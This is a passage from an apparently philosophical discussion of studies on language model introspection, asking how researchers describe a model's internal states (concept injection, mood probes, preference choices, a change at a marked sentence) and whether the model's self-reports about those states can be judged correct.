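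These results are a reason to be cautious about reports such as "I am 80% confident that it will fail", though the study did not test them. The number might depend on an internal state without measuring the model's confidence, and the model might not have been in that state before it was asked.

### Where the labels come from

To judge whether a model has reported its state correctly, researchers need their own description of that state. They therefore need a check for internal states similar to the second check, on what the speaker's words mean.

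| Study | Description of the state | Reason for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | The concept of bread | A request to talk about bread produced the pattern |
| Martorell and Bianchi | Happiness | The pattern separates replies by a model told to be happy from replies by one told to be sad |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Giving weight to noise | The model's choices vary with the noise of the machines |
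| Rubin and colleagues | A change at sentence 4 | The researchers made the change there |

The first two descriptions come close to assuming that a state is about whatever produces it, which is the simple causal theory that has trouble explaining error. The researchers also checked that the patterns affect what the model writes, but this does not settle exactly what the patterns represent. A request to talk about bread might produce a pattern as closely related to baking as to bread. If the model then reported that it was thinking about flour, its report might describe the pattern better than the researchers' description does. Martorell and Bianchi similarly allow that their probes may measure the mood a text expresses rather than the model's own mood.

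Lindsey reversed some of his patterns before injecting them into Claude. Claude detected the reversed patterns about as often as the originals. In these trials and in others with random patterns, the words it reported detecting included "Pennsylvania" and "mirror". Lindsey suspected that the words were made up, but he could not be sure, because nobody knows what the reverse of a pattern for bread, for example, would represent.

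Atkinson and colleagues work back from choices to preferences, much as success semantics works back from actions to beliefs and desires, so their method faces a version of the problem about the man's bet on the train. A model that always picks the quieter washing machine might be choosing well for someone who likes quiet, or badly for someone who likes noise. The model is told to pick the machine that the character would prefer, but this rules out the second possibility only if the model understands the instructions as people do. An inferentialist would also want to know what the model concludes from the preference, such as whether it would recommend a quiet dishwasher too.

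Rubin and colleagues avoid all these difficulties because "sentence 4" specifies where the change was, not what it was about. This lets them say with confidence when the model's answer is right, but it also means their experiment cannot show whether a model can report what it believes.
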